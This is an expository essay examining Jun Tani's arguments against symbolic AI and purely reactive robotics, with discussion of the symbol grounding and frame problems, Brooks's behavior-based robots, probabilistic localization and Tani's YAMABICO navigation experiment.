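# Jun Tani's critique of symbolic AI and purely reactive robotics

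## Symbolic AI, reactive robots and Tani's position between them

Robot builders have long disagreed about what a machine needs inside it to act intelligently. Symbolic AI, or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), treats thinking as the manipulation of discrete symbols according to rules. The robot stores a description of its surroundings, reasons over it and then moves. Behavior-based robotics, the approach of MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, drops the central description and builds robots from layers of simple behaviors that link sensors directly to motors. Jun Tani is a professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists earlier posts at Sony's computer science laboratory, the RIKEN Brain Science Institute and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. He argues that robots that reason with discrete symbols lose their connection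 to the physical world, and that robots that only react to their sensors have no inner view of it. He controls his own robots with recurrent neural networks, which feed part of their activity back into themselves so that their output depends on past inputs. He trains these networks to predict what the robot will sense.

### What symbols are good for

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad drew on the theory of computation to give a technical definition of a symbol system. Such a system consists of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules, also made of tokens, combine and recombine these tokens according to their shape, not their meaning. Some tokens are atomic and others are strings of atoms, and an interpreter can give the whole system a consistent meaning, part by part. A thermostat is not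 a symbol system because it contains no explicit rules, although an observer may describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees".

Cognitivism is the view in psychology and philosophy that the human mind works by manipulating internal symbols. Harnad uses the word more broadly, for psychology's turn from behaviorism to studying the hidden processes behind behavior, but says the symbolic version prevailed for several decades.

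Symbolic AI is powerful because its tokens are arbitrary. A token for a box has no width, weight or position of its own, so nothing physical restricts where a rule may place it, and a small stock of tokens and rules yields an unlimited number of expressions. This explains compositionality, the capacity to build new wholes, such as sentences or actions, by recombining known parts. Anyone who understands "the red block is behind the gray one" can also understand the sentence with the colors exchanged. According to Harnad, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn drew on this in 1988 to argue that because human language, logic, mathematics and chess look symbolic, the natural hypothesis is that the processes behind them are symbolic too. They also used compositionality to argue against neural networks, whose patterns of connections do not separate and recombine according to a formal syntax. Tani's robots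 run on neural networks, so this argument applies to his work.

The same advantage appears when a machine plans. From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute in California developed Shakey, an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. A large computer steered it by radio through half a dozen rooms of painted blocks. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) describe its software in *Shakey*, a retrospective on the project. The computer represented the robot's world as statements in predicate calculus, a formal logic of objects and relations. One statement gave the robot's coordinates, another recorded that a certain door was open, and a third, inroom(o1, r2), recorded which room an object was in.

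Shakey's programmers wrote a library of actions such as going through a doorway or pushing an object. A planning program, STRIPS, combined these actions to reach goals that took more than one. It compared the goal with the current description of the world, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and then treated whatever that action required as a new goal. The team later found a way to replace the constants in a finished plan with variables, so that a plan for one door and box could be reused for others. Another program monitored the plan's execution, replanned when something went wrong, and took advantage when the robot was closer to its goal than expected.

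Tani draws a more pessimistic lesson from the project. In the review *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world*, he and the philosopher Jeffrey White (2020) count Shakey among the results that fell short of an early belief that formal descriptions and rational computation would be enough for human-level cognition in robots. The record is consistent with both readings. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, reprints the team's description of its first test environment as "real, but contrived". The researchers painted the blocks a uniform red, gray or white, arranged the lighting to eliminate nearly all shadows, and chose floor tiles without visible markings. Even then, according to Brooks (1991) in *Intelligence Without Reason*, robots of this type spent much of their computing time on perception and on building the world model, and relatively little on planning. Shakey is therefore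 good evidence that symbols suit planning, but much weaker evidence that anyone knew how to get from a camera image of an ordinary room to a statement like inroom(o1, r2).

### Two problems with symbols

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols inside a system get their meaning from the world rather than from the people who interpret them. A robot may store the statement that a cup is in the cupboard and reason correctly from it, even though only its programmer knows what a cup is. Harnad compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more signs the learner does not understand.

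Defenders of symbolic AI usually reply that the symbols acquire meaning once someone properly connects the system to the world through cameras and other peripheral devices. Harnad thinks this badly underestimates the difficulty, because picking out the objects a symbol refers to, from the endless variety of images they cast on a sensor, is almost the whole problem of cognition. His own solution keeps symbols but builds them from sensory input. The system uses analog copies of that input to judge how alike two horses look, and learned feature detectors to tell horses from mules and donkeys. The name "horse" is then connected to the output of those detectors.

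The frame problem arises later, when the robot acts. It is the difficulty of specifying, in a symbolic description, what an action leaves unchanged and which facts are relevant to it. When the robot takes the cup out of the cupboard, its program must update the cup's location, keep the teapot's location the same, and record that a spoon resting in the cup has moved too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives this example and distinguishes a technical version of the problem from a philosophical one.

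In the technical version, a program has two rules: painting an object gives it a new color, and moving it gives it a new position. The robot paints a red object blue and moves it to the garden. Classical logic can prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the rules don't rule out that moving an object changes its color. The programmer can add a "frame axiom" for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, close to 1,000 for 20 actions and 50 properties. A default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary would be far shorter, but classical logic cannot express it, because a default has to give way to exceptions and a new premise in classical logic never cancels an old conclusion.

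Researchers at Shakey's laboratory met the frame problem early, and Raphael (1970) wrote in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* that he had no solution to present. STRIPS worked around the problem by assuming that an action changes only the facts on its lists of additions and deletions. *STRIPS, a retrospective* describes this assumption as the key technical contribution of the work. Logicians have since developed formalisms that handle defaults, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

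The philosophical version remains open. A robot with many beliefs cannot check them all after every movement, so it needs to consider only the relevant ones, but relevance depends on the task. After taking a cup out of a cupboard, a robot making tea needs to consider that it can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to consider the bare patch of shelf. If the robot uses rules to decide which facts matter in each context, it needs further rules to recognize the context, which the critic Hubert Dreyfus saw as the start of a regress.

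Critics of symbolic AI often mention the symbol grounding problem and the frame problem together, but solving one would not solve the other. A robot with a perfectly grounded "cup" symbol would still have to work out what follows from moving the cup, and a program could keep its database in perfect order even if its symbols meant nothing to it. Dropping symbols would not obviously solve the philosophical frame problem either. The encyclopedia notes that some philosophers argue it arises for neural networks too.

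### Brooks's alternative

Brooks thought the stored model itself was the problem. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he lists the frame problem among the drawbacks of relying on symbols and proposes instead to connect robots to the world through sensors and motors from the start. He argues that "the world is its own best model". Unlike a stored description, the world is always current and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense it appropriately and often enough. If no internal token stands for a cup, nobody has to explain how the token came to mean a cup. Tani and White summarize his position as "no representation and thus no grounding problem".

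Each layer of control in his robots connects perception to action by itself, and engineers add new layers without removing the old ones. In the robot Allen, the lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, added up the forces and moved the robot accordingly. A second layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds, and a third steered toward distant places, while the first kept the robot away from obstacles.

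Herbert, a later robot, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from desks, although its behavior modules exchanged no messages. A laser system found a can and drove the robot until its arm faced the can. The arm started moving when its modules detected that the wheels had stopped, which was the only cue they received, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hold out a can and the robot would take it. Brooks considers it an advantage that such a robot needs no internal expectations about what will happen next, whereas Tani holds that a robot has to predict.

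Brooks also argues from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He infers that moving and surviving in a changing environment is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reason are fairly simple once that ability is in place. He also considers the possibility that progress sped up because evolution had found symbols, and answers that symbol-based mobile robots perform worse than his own. That is a fair point about moving around a room, but it is hardly evidence about language, which his robots did not attempt. Brooks concedes that both camps can offer only "vague hopes" of generalizing from what they have built. Dreyfus, who had some sympathy for the approach, made a related complaint, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the early robots of this kind "finesse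 rather than solve" the frame problem.

Tani and White's summary of Brooks is somewhat too strong. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his protest that he rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". Toto, a robot from his group, built a map. Whenever it recognized a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, one of its behavior modules assigned itself to that place and linked to the modules for neighboring places. Activation then spread from a goal through these links and guided the robot to it.

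Behavior-based robots are thus not always purely reactive. A purely reactive robot acts only on its present sensor readings, without memory or prediction, which nearly describes Herbert but not Toto. Toto's later development lends Tani some support, because after its developers gave it a form of expectation based on context, it could cope with getting lost and find its place on the map again.

### One continuous system

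Tani and White describe their field, cognitive neurorobotics, as a combination of cognitive robotics and neurorobotics. Cognitive robotics aims at human-level intelligence in robots, using rather conventional symbolic methods. Neurorobotics tries to reproduce the adaptive behavior of living things with models inspired by neuroscience. Most neurorobotics researchers, they say, have inherited the outlook of behavior-based robotics. They stay close to the processing of sensation and movement and hesitate to explore the mechanisms of higher human cognition. Tani and White do not dispute what this research has achieved with simple adaptive behavior, but they object that it goes no further.

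Other researchers have built hybrid systems that put a symbolic planner on top of a reactive controller, with an interface between them. The word "marriage" could suggest this design, but Tani and White reject it because, they argue, its two levels lack a shared metric space, a common set of continuous quantities in which each level could adjust the other by degrees. Brooks also distrusted hybrids, but because he thought the reactive part improved performance only a little and postponed the moment when the limits of the reasoning part would show.

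Tani wants a robot to plan and respond to its senses using a single continuous system, pursuing the goals of cognitive robotics with the methods of neurorobotics. In one network that his group developed, the recurrent neural network with parametric biases, a short list of real numbers serves as the robot's intention. The network uses these numbers to predict what the robot will see and how its body will move. The prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and what the robot then senses, travels back through the network and adjusts the numbers in small steps until the prediction fits better. Plans and sensations therefore don't have to be translated between separate formats. In *Exploring Robotic Minds*, Tani (2016) argues that symbols and concepts can emerge from this repeated exchange between a top-down view that acts on the world and a bottom-up recognition of the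 result.

"Symbols" cannot have quite its classical meaning in that claim. Harnad defines a symbol as an arbitrary token in a system of explicit, recombinable parts, and a region in a network's continuous activity is neither arbitrary nor explicit. He warned that anyone who loosens the definition risks being left with a metaphor. Tani can accept the looser sense, but then he has to explain compositionality without relying on the strict one. His networks have to recombine what they have learned into sentences and actions they have never encountered, as STRIPS did with doors and boxes.

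## Tani's argument that discrete symbols create the grounding problem

Tani argues that the symbol grounding problem arises because symbols are discrete and sensations are continuous, so neither can gradually adjust to the other. *Studies of symbols from "robot science"* (2010), his review in Japanese, traces his interest in the problem to a laboratory visit before he became a researcher. A mobile robot drove up to a refrigerator and said in a synthetic voice that this was a refrigerator. His colleagues admired the engineering, but Tani wondered what the word could mean to a robot that had no arms and had never opened a refrigerator. To him, it meant coming home on a summer night, feeling the cold air and groping for a can of beer.

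### The argument in steps

Tani applied this argument to robot navigation in *Symbols and Dynamics in Embodied Cognition* (2003) and restated it more generally in *Self-Organization and Compositionality in Cognitive Brains*, a 2014 paper. Together, the two papers argue as follows:

1. A robot that plans needs an internal model with which it can work out the consequences of its actions.
2. In the usual design, this model consists of symbols, which have no physical dimensions and therefore no distances between them.
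3. Sensor readings and movements are continuous quantities. Two readings can differ by a little or by a lot.
4. The model and the sensors will sometimes disagree. To settle the conflict, each level has to give way a little, again and again, until they reach a compromise.
5. A symbol cannot give way a little. The system either keeps it or replaces it with another one, and an interface between the two levels doesn't change this.
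6. The robot therefore cannot resolve such conflicts by its own operations, and this failure is what Tani calls the symbol grounding problem.
7. If the higher level is also a continuous system, the two levels share a metric space and can adjust to each other.

In 2003 Tani blamed the grounding problem on "lacking a shared metric space", which is a narrower claim than saying that cognitivism creates the problem. He objects to the discreteness of symbols, but he wants his robots to have internal models.

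The statement that symbols have no metric is not strictly true, because mathematicians can define a distance on any set, for example by placing every two different symbols exactly one unit apart. Such a distance is of no use here, because it has no values between zero and one. Tani's argument depends on the symbolic level having no intermediate positions, which is true of ordinary symbols.

A hypothetical robot shows the difficulty. It finds its way along a corridor by measuring the width of each opening in the wall, and labels an opening "wide" if the reading is at least 1.00 meter and "narrow" otherwise. Its map is a finite state machine, a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them. In state 1, the label "wide" takes the machine to state 2, and in state 2, "corner" takes it to state 3.

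The opening that follows state 1 is 1.02 meters across. On most trips the sensor's reading is close enough for the machine to move to the next state. On one trip it reads 0.99 meters. An error of only three centimeters changes the label to "narrow", and state 1 has no rule for that label. The machine stops, even though the robot is exactly where the map puts it.

If a person had been standing in the opening and the sensor had read 0.30 meters, the label would have been the same. Because the machine gets the same input from a near miss and a gross error, it cannot respond more mildly to the first. A network that had predicted 1.02 meters would register an error of 0.03 meters for the near miss and 0.72 meters for the person, and could correct itself by a small or a large amount.

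In Tani's 2003 example, noise makes the robot miss a landmark and the finite state machine "will simply halt". He grants that such landmark maps work much better than maps in global coordinates. He thinks better landmark recognition would make the failure rarer but would not remove its cause. Later in the paper he qualifies the claim, saying that symbol systems halt unless they have extra mechanisms for handling exceptions. In 2010 Tani says only that recovery is difficult, because the description of a finite state machine covers normal operation and there is no guarantee of what happens outside it.

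The later version is easier to defend, because the landmark-based systems that Tani cites include Toto, which could eventually recover from getting lost.

### The observer outside the symbols

In the 2003 paper, Tani also argues that the symbol grounding problem has a deeper cause. The designer of a finite state machine lists the states and then defines the transitions between them. A separate mechanism must look up the current state, compare the input with the rules and select the next state. Tani calls this mechanism an external observer because it stands outside the descriptions it reads and manipulates. He argues that a robot will face the symbol grounding problem as long as it contains such an observer.

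The next state of Tani's network follows from its present state, the sensor readings and the strengths of its connections, not from a list it consults. A researcher who plots these states may find a pattern that resembles a finite state machine, but the network never uses the plot. The network's description and the manipulation of that description are one process, so nothing inside the robot reads symbols and there are no symbols to ground.

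This diagnosis does not fit well with the argument about halting, because Tani treats whether a system has a reader and whether it can recover as one matter when they are separate. An old washing machine moves through its program using a rotating drum with raised cams. No part of it reads a table, yet it is a finite state machine, and it can get stuck in a situation its designers did not foresee. A program that does read a table, on the other hand, can contain rules for recovering from bad input.

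"Observer" is also a loose word for a program that looks up rules, because the program matches tokens by their shape without understanding them. Harnad was worried about the human observer who knows what the tokens stand for. In *Problems, Problems* (1993), he compares an ungrounded symbol system to a book, whose sentences are about something only because readers can interpret them. Removing the table-reading program from a robot does not by itself remove the need for this human interpreter.

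Tani makes a related point about language in the 2010 review. Linguists can derive rules of grammar from what people have said, but this doesn't show that speakers use those rules to produce sentences. Six-year-olds speak fluently and learn only later, at school, that grammar exists. Adults also talk mostly without consulting rules, although they may think about where a relative clause belongs when they write an academic paper. Tani wants to explain the automatic kind of speech, which he expects the brain to handle differently from the deliberate use of grammar. He cites an imaging study in which complex hierarchical grammar activated Broca's area, while simpler grammar produced activity spread across the brain.

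Tani's argument from description shows that a correct description of behavior need not describe the mechanism behind it. This weakens any inference from the grammar of a language to symbols in the head, including Fodor and Pylyshyn's, but it does not show that the symbols are absent. A cognitivist can reply that the brain applies the rules unconsciously, and a six-year-old's ignorance of grammar is no evidence against that. To decide between the two accounts, Tani needs a network that produces grammatical combinations without explicit rules.

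### Why Tani rejects hybrid systems

Harnad's own remedy was to keep the symbols and connect them to learned detectors. His 1993 commentary describes the resulting system as constrained both by the usual formal rules and, from the bottom up, by the mechanisms that sort sensory input into categories.

In 2010 Tani drew this design as a stack of three layers, with symbol manipulation at the top, sensory-motor patterns at the bottom and a "soft" pattern matcher, such as a neural network, in between. He called it an engineering solution and conceded that most AI robots of the time extended it, and that they worked. He objected that symbols, which lack physical dimensions, cannot truly interact with patterns that have them, so any interface between the two remains arbitrary.

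The 1.00-meter threshold in the corridor example can fairly be called "arbitrary", since a programmer might have set it at 0.95. The word fits Harnad's detectors less well, because they learn from experience which features separate one category from another. A detector that confuses horses with mules will cause mistakes, and it can learn from them.

Tani's case is stronger on what happens after a conflict. He wants each level to influence the other, so that when one pushes, the other can "pull back elastically" (in the words of his 2014 paper). Harnad says much more about how sensation shapes symbols than about how an active symbol should change what the robot perceives.

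*Autonomy of 'Self' at Criticality* (2009) describes one of Tani's robots that combines top-down prediction with bottom-up perception. It travels around a closed workspace and uses a camera to recognize colored objects and corners. While one network interprets the camera image, another predicts the next landmark and biases the interpretation toward it. If the prediction and the image don't match, the robot may perceive a blend of the two. Accurate predictions strengthen this bias and shorten the time the robot spends looking, while errors have the opposite effect.

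Tani gave the most precise version of his objection to hybrids in a dialogue printed in the CDS Newsletter's *Hierarchical Predictive Coding in Autonomous AI and Development* (2017). His networks are differentiable, so a small change in any connection produces a small, calculable change in the output. A training procedure can therefore trace a prediction error backward through the whole system to calculate how much each part contributed. He argues that this allows useful structure, such as a division between fast and slow levels, to develop through learning, and that nobody should expect the same from "patchy assemblies of different computational schemes".

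In the corridor example, moving a reading from 1.02 to 1.01 meters leaves the label unchanged, while moving it from 1.00 to 0.99 changes it. The slope of this function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. An error at the symbolic level therefore cannot be used to determine how to adjust anything below the threshold function. This is an obstacle to training, and it gives "no shared metric space" a definite technical meaning.

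Other contributors to the dialogue were less strict about design. The neuroscientist Karl Friston agreed with Tani about patchy assemblies. Douglas Blank, James Marshall and Lisa Meeden, who use similar networks, called Tani's training method promising but not essential. The roboticist Stéphane Doncieux pointed out that researchers can usually look only for the structures they already expect, which makes it hard to study a network that is supposed to develop its own structures. He thought researchers could either find a method that deals with this problem or partly give up on emergence and use neural networks as modules in a hybrid system.

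In *20 Years After The Embodied Mind*, the philosopher Vincent Müller defends the hybrid option on more general grounds. He argues that cognitivism has retreated to positions that are easier to hold, and that purely syntactic processing is compatible with a body that supplies the grounding. Cognitivists who hold these positions often limit rule-based processing to conscious decisions. Tani's example of the adult who thinks about relative clauses allows for this limited role.

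### A robot that keeps probabilities

A robot can keep a probability for every place on its map and update the probabilities with each reading, instead of committing to one current state. The places remain discrete, so this method is a direct test of the claim that discrete states prevent recovery.

Suppose the robot in the corridor assigns a probability of 0.90 to being at the wide opening and 0.10 to being at a narrow opening elsewhere. Its sensor labels one landmark in ten incorrectly. When the sensor outputs "narrow", Bayes' rule multiplies each place's probability by the chance of getting that label there. This gives 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 for the wide opening and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the narrow one, or 0.50 each after rescaling.

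The robot is now unsure where it is, but it can keep driving. If the map shows a corner after the wide opening and none after the narrow one, and the next label is "corner", the products are 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 and 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05. Dividing each by their sum brings the probabilities back to 0.90 and 0.10.

The robot does even better if it uses the measured width directly instead of the labels. Suppose readings are normally distributed around 1.02 meters at the wide opening and 0.80 meters at the narrow one, with a standard deviation of 0.05 meters at both. A reading of 0.99 is then more than a thousand times as likely at the wide opening, and the probability that the robot is there rises from 0.90 to above 0.999. The reading that stopped the finite state machine now confirms the robot's position. The map still consists of separate places, so the threshold and the rule that only one state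 could be active caused the failure.

Tani anticipated part of this objection. In a footnote to the 2003 paper, he accepts that an extra algorithm could estimate the current state by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the state that makes the readings most probable. He answers that such an algorithm "could generate another symbol grounding problem", but does not explain how. Perhaps he means that somebody has to tell the algorithm which readings to expect at each place, so it would again depend on the designer's knowledge. But a robot can learn what to expect from its own travels, just as Tani's network learns its connections from recorded journeys. Tani gives no reason in the footnote to think that the estimator would be less grounded than the network.

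Tani's second reply, in the 2009 paper, is that symbol systems and probabilistic models both "require arbitrary partitioning" of a continuous space into discrete states. This is true of the corridor map, but not of probabilistic models in general. A Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics, tracks a position as a continuous estimate with a margin of error. Tani's later work provides another counterexample, since he reports in the 2017 dialogue that his group has been building recurrent networks that are both continuous and probabilistic.

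The reply also applies to his own robots. In the camera experiment from the same 2009 paper, separate networks sort the landmarks, their directions and the distances traveled into categories before the recurrent network predicts the next ones. In the navigation experiment from the 2003 paper, a pre-programmed routine determines what counts as a branching point, and the robot's choice at each one is either 0 or 1. Tani acknowledged the pre-programming and went on to study how a robot could learn such divisions. These robots show that a continuous network can work well when built on a discrete partition, which is close to what defenders of hybrid systems maintain.

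In 2014, Tani added a different objection to hidden Markov models, which combine discrete states with probabilities for moving between them. When such a model generates behavior, an external random process selects the next action, whereas his network produces equally varied behavior from its own deterministic dynamics. This difference may matter for a theory of spontaneous action, but the objection doesn't apply to localization, because updating probabilities with Bayes' rule involves no random choice.

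The probabilistic robot supports Tani in one respect. It recovers because a reading can shift its probabilities by a little or a lot, whereas a bare finite state machine has no such continuous quantities. Tani is right that the two levels need something graded between them, but this doesn't require giving up discrete states. Training doesn't require giving them up either, since the probability of a series of readings changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

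### Does the argument extend to the frame problem?

The 2003 paper attributes the problems of symbol grounding and "situatedness" to the missing metric space. Situatedness concerns keeping the robot's internal processes in step with its actual circumstances. The paper does not discuss the frame problem. In the 2014 paper, Tani cites *The Robot's Dilemma*, Pylyshyn's book on the frame problem, but the citation supports a sentence about grounding symbols in the flow of sensation and movement. Extending his argument to the frame problem is therefore an inference. The textbook chapter *Cognition is Embodied* (2017) makes the connection explicitly, listing symbol grounding and the frame problem among the fundamental problems that symbol-processing systems cannot solve satisfactorily.

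The inference is plausible for the technical version of the problem. A symbolic description needs frame axioms because it consists of separate statements. A network that predicts the robot's next sensory input produces the whole input at once, including the parts that stay the same. If the teapot usually stays put when the cup moves, the network can learn this from experience without a frame axiom.

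Harnad draws a more general link in his 1993 commentary, treating the frame problem as a symptom of the grounding problem. People test a symbol system on a few cases, find that its output makes sense and credit it with understanding. Then it behaves as if everything in a room ceased to exist when someone left. According to Harnad, the system never understood rooms, and adding more sentences to its database only delays the next such failure. If he is right and Tani can solve the grounding problem, the frame problem should become easier to solve.

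Harnad's account is better at explaining why such failures surprise people than how a grounded system would avoid them, because grounding alone does not settle the philosophical question of relevance. That question did not arise for Tani's navigation robot, because it had one kind of sensor, one workspace and one task, and its designers had already decided what was relevant.

### What the network's states are about

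Tani and Harnad use "symbol grounding problem" to mean different things. In the 2003 paper, Tani defines it as a discrepancy between objects and their symbolic representations that the system cannot resolve by its own operations. For Harnad, it is the problem of how symbols can mean something without an outside interpreter. Either problem can occur without the other. A tourist lost in a foreign city cannot match the streets to the map but knows what "church" means, while a thermostat corrects every discrepancy it registers without meaning anything by it. Tani's argument is mainly about correcting discrepancies, though the refrigerator that first puzzled him raises the question of meaning.

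Removing the symbols does not answer Harnad's question of what connects a token to a cup, because the same question applies to a pattern of network activity. Suppose one region of a network's activity occurs only when the robot is at a particular corner. A researcher who compares the plot with the floor plan can say that the region stands for the corner. But it might equally stand for a certain pattern of range readings, or for the series of turns that led there, and the network's activity would be the same in each case.

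Tani has the beginning of an answer. His network's states lead to predictions, and the robot can detect wrong predictions through its own sensors, without a human checking the result. This gives the states a connection to the world that the statements in Shakey's database lacked until a programmer supplied it. The robot's ability to detect its own errors also matters because a theory of meaning needs to account for error.

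A robot that predicts the next reading of its range sensor has learned something about the shape of its surroundings, but this is still a limited kind of meaning. If it stopped in front of a refrigerator, it would understand no more about cold beer than the robot Tani saw. It falls short of Harnad's 1993 standard, which was a robot that could discriminate, manipulate, name and discuss things as well as people do.

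## Why Tani thinks a robot must predict, and the navigation experiment

Tani makes two arguments against robots that only react to their sensors. The first is about which tasks such a robot can do, and the second is about whether it has a point of view. The first is much easier to test by experiment.

### Junctions that look alike

Suppose a delivery robot has to turn left at junction A and go straight ahead at junction B. The walls have the same shape at both, so its range sensor gives the same reading, p. A purely reactive robot follows a rule that assigns one action to each reading, so whichever action the rule assigns to p will be wrong at one of the junctions. More training cannot help, because no function gives two outputs for one input. Choosing at random helps little, because a robot that turns left with probability q gets both junctions right with probability q(1 − q), which is at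 most one in four.

The robot can solve the problem by remembering one fact, such as whether it has just passed a dead end. If it always passes one just before A and never just before B, it can set a number c to 1 after a dead end and to 0 otherwise. Its rule can then assign "left" to p when c = 1 and "straight" to p when c = 0.

A better sensor might also tell A from B. Tani (1996), in *Model-Based Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation from the Dynamical Systems Perspective*, mentions researchers who gave their robots a compass or a running estimate of position for this purpose. But Tani and Fukumura, in *A Dynamical Systems Approach for a Learnable Autonomous Robot*, set a task that a robot could not solve from its current position alone, even if it sensed that position perfectly. They taught a wheeled robot called YAMABICO to alternate between a figure of eight and a single loop. Both routes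 leave from the same junction, so the correct turn depends on which route the robot has just finished. A trainer guided the robot from ten starting places, and afterward it settled into the right cycle wherever it started. At the shared junction, the range readings were noisy and did not show which route came next, but the state of the memory units in the robot's neural network clearly differed between the two cases.

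This robot's network mapped the sensor reading and the memory directly to a turn, without predicting anything. The look-alike junctions therefore show that some tasks require memory and that a purely reactive robot cannot do them, but they do not show that a robot must predict.

Tani argues that a robot must predict because its goals can change. A robot trained on the figure of eight has learned a skill and would need new training to follow a different route. A robot that has learned what it will sense after each possible turn can work out a route to any goal in the same workspace. Tani calls this model-based learning, as opposed to skill-based learning.

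### The pinball comparison

In his 2009 paper, Tani admits that reflex robots are interesting to watch at first, but writes that after a while they begin to seem like "steel balls in pinball machines", bouncing off the pins until they disappear down a hole. He thinks their main problem is that they lack "subjectivity", not that they are too simple. By subjectivity he means a view of their own, developed through experience, that would let them anticipate and interpret the results of their actions. *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure* (White and Tani, 2017) repeats the pinball comparison in a discussion of machine consciousness.

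This argument supports a conclusion about agency, not performance. A reactive robot could clean a floor perfectly and still resemble a pinball. The argument is weak as it stands, because it starts from an observer's boredom, and people can be bored by things that have minds. Obeying fixed laws can't be what distinguishes a pinball from an agent either, since Tani's own networks are deterministic.

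The comparison works better as a point about error. Unlike a steel ball hitting a pin, a robot that predicts can be wrong about what happens. Tani thinks the boundary between a subject and the world becomes noticeable when expectations fail. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, in which a carpenter notices the hammer as a separate thing only when the hammering goes wrong. But the ability to make errors is not enough for a point of view. A weather-forecasting program makes predictions and can record its mistakes, and few people would say it has subjectivity.

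### Behavior-based robots that expect and plan

Neither argument applies to all behavior-based robots. In his 1991 survey *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks reports that researchers in his tradition had built systems with representations, expectations, plans and goals, but without central or symbolic representations. He describes even Allen as only "almost entirely" reactive, because it had a goal-seeking layer. Another example is Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game and could predict the consequences of an action such as launching a projectile.

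Toto, the landmark-mapping robot that Maja Mataric built at MIT, is the clearest counterexample. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (Mataric, 1990) describes its three layers of control. Reflex-like rules made the robot follow walls, a second layer extracted landmarks from its motion, and a third built the map. *Integration of representation into goal-driven behavior-based robots* (Mataric, 1992) describes how Toto could take any known landmark as a goal and follow the shortest known path to it. If it could not reach the goal, it detected the failure, updated the map and looked for another route. Mataric tested it in more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office. According to the publisher's summary of a reprint, sensor noise made Toto miss landmarks in about a third of the trials.

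Tani knew this work and did not call it reactive. He objected to Toto's map for the same reason he objects to any finite state machine.

### Which activities need more than reaction

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, asks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991) how much a creature can do by reacting alone. He was responding to Brooks's suggestion that 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts, and he grants that a surprising amount doesn't. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, is visually difficult but requires no planning, because a correctly placed piece never makes a later one impossible to place. In general, reaction works when a creature can perceive enough cues to choose an action and no choice leaves it stuck later.

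Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that do not meet these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, whose behavior one often has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers;
- understanding a situation from an objective perspective, as when following a new recipe or taking advice;
- solving problems, such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator;
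- creative activities that no stimulus triggers, including much of language and music.

Tani illustrates the need to look ahead with his drive home. He often drives on autopilot, but at some point he has to choose between a boulevard and the highway, and he chooses based on what he imagines will come next. A creature that relies on perception alone can anticipate the future only if the present contains some sign of it.

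Navigation beyond sensor range belongs to the second item on the list, so a robot that plans routes addresses only part of the critique. Kirsh also argues that prediction is not enough without concepts, which let a creature recognize a property that several things share and combine it with other properties in new judgments. He allows that a system might do this without identifiable internal symbols, so his view doesn't rule out Tani's approach. But planning a route through a few junctions is a modest test of that ability.

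### How YAMABICO learned its workspace

Tani's 1996 experiment used YAMABICO, the same robot as in the figure-of-eight task, but this time the network had to predict. The robot measured distances in 24 directions across a 160-degree arc in front of it. It had no access to its global position, no marked landmarks and no map.

A fixed program steered the robot toward the most open direction. When a second open direction appeared, the program treated the spot as a junction and got a decision from the network level, either 0 to keep going or 1 to take the new branch. At a dead end, it turned the robot around. Another network, trained separately, compressed the 24 distances into a few numbers. These numbers and the distance traveled since the last junction made up the sensory reading p.

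The recurrent network worked only at these junctions and dead ends. At the nth one, it received the reading pₙ, the turn xₙ and a set of four context numbers cₙ, and computed two things:

- the predicted next reading, p̂ₙ₊₁ = f(pₙ, xₙ, cₙ);
- the next context, cₙ₊₁ = g(pₙ, xₙ, cₙ).

The context serves the same purpose as the remembered dead end in the delivery example, except that no one specifies in advance what it should store. YAMABICO first wandered, choosing turns at random. Tani then trained the network on the recorded journeys, adjusting its connections to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual readings. When the results were poor, he collected more data and trained it again.

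Tani tested the network on ten trips after each round of training. The network began each trip with a random context, which at first did not reflect the robot's position. Once the network had predicted two readings in a row closely enough, he stopped the robot and had the network predict the next seven readings for a given series of turns. The robot then made those turns.

| Training samples | Average steps before the network predicted well | Mean squared error of the forecasts |
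|---|---|---|
| 49 | 19.4 | 0.131 |
| 102 | 9.6 | 0.072 |
| 193 | 5.2 | 0.009 |

These errors correspond to a typical miss of about 0.36 after the first round and 0.09 after the last, on outputs that range from 0 to 1. The first network could usually predict no more than three steps ahead and seemed to have memorized particular journeys. The last network could predict journeys the robot had never made. In his 2003 account, Tani adds that the robot always began to predict correctly within ten steps, wherever it started.

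To make a forecast, the network runs without the sensors and uses each predicted reading as its next input. In one test, Tani gave it the turns 1100111. At the seventh step, both the predicted reading and the context were almost the same as at the start, so the network had forecast a return to the starting point. The robot then drove a figure of eight and returned there. The match in context matters because a matching reading alone could have come from another junction that looked similar.

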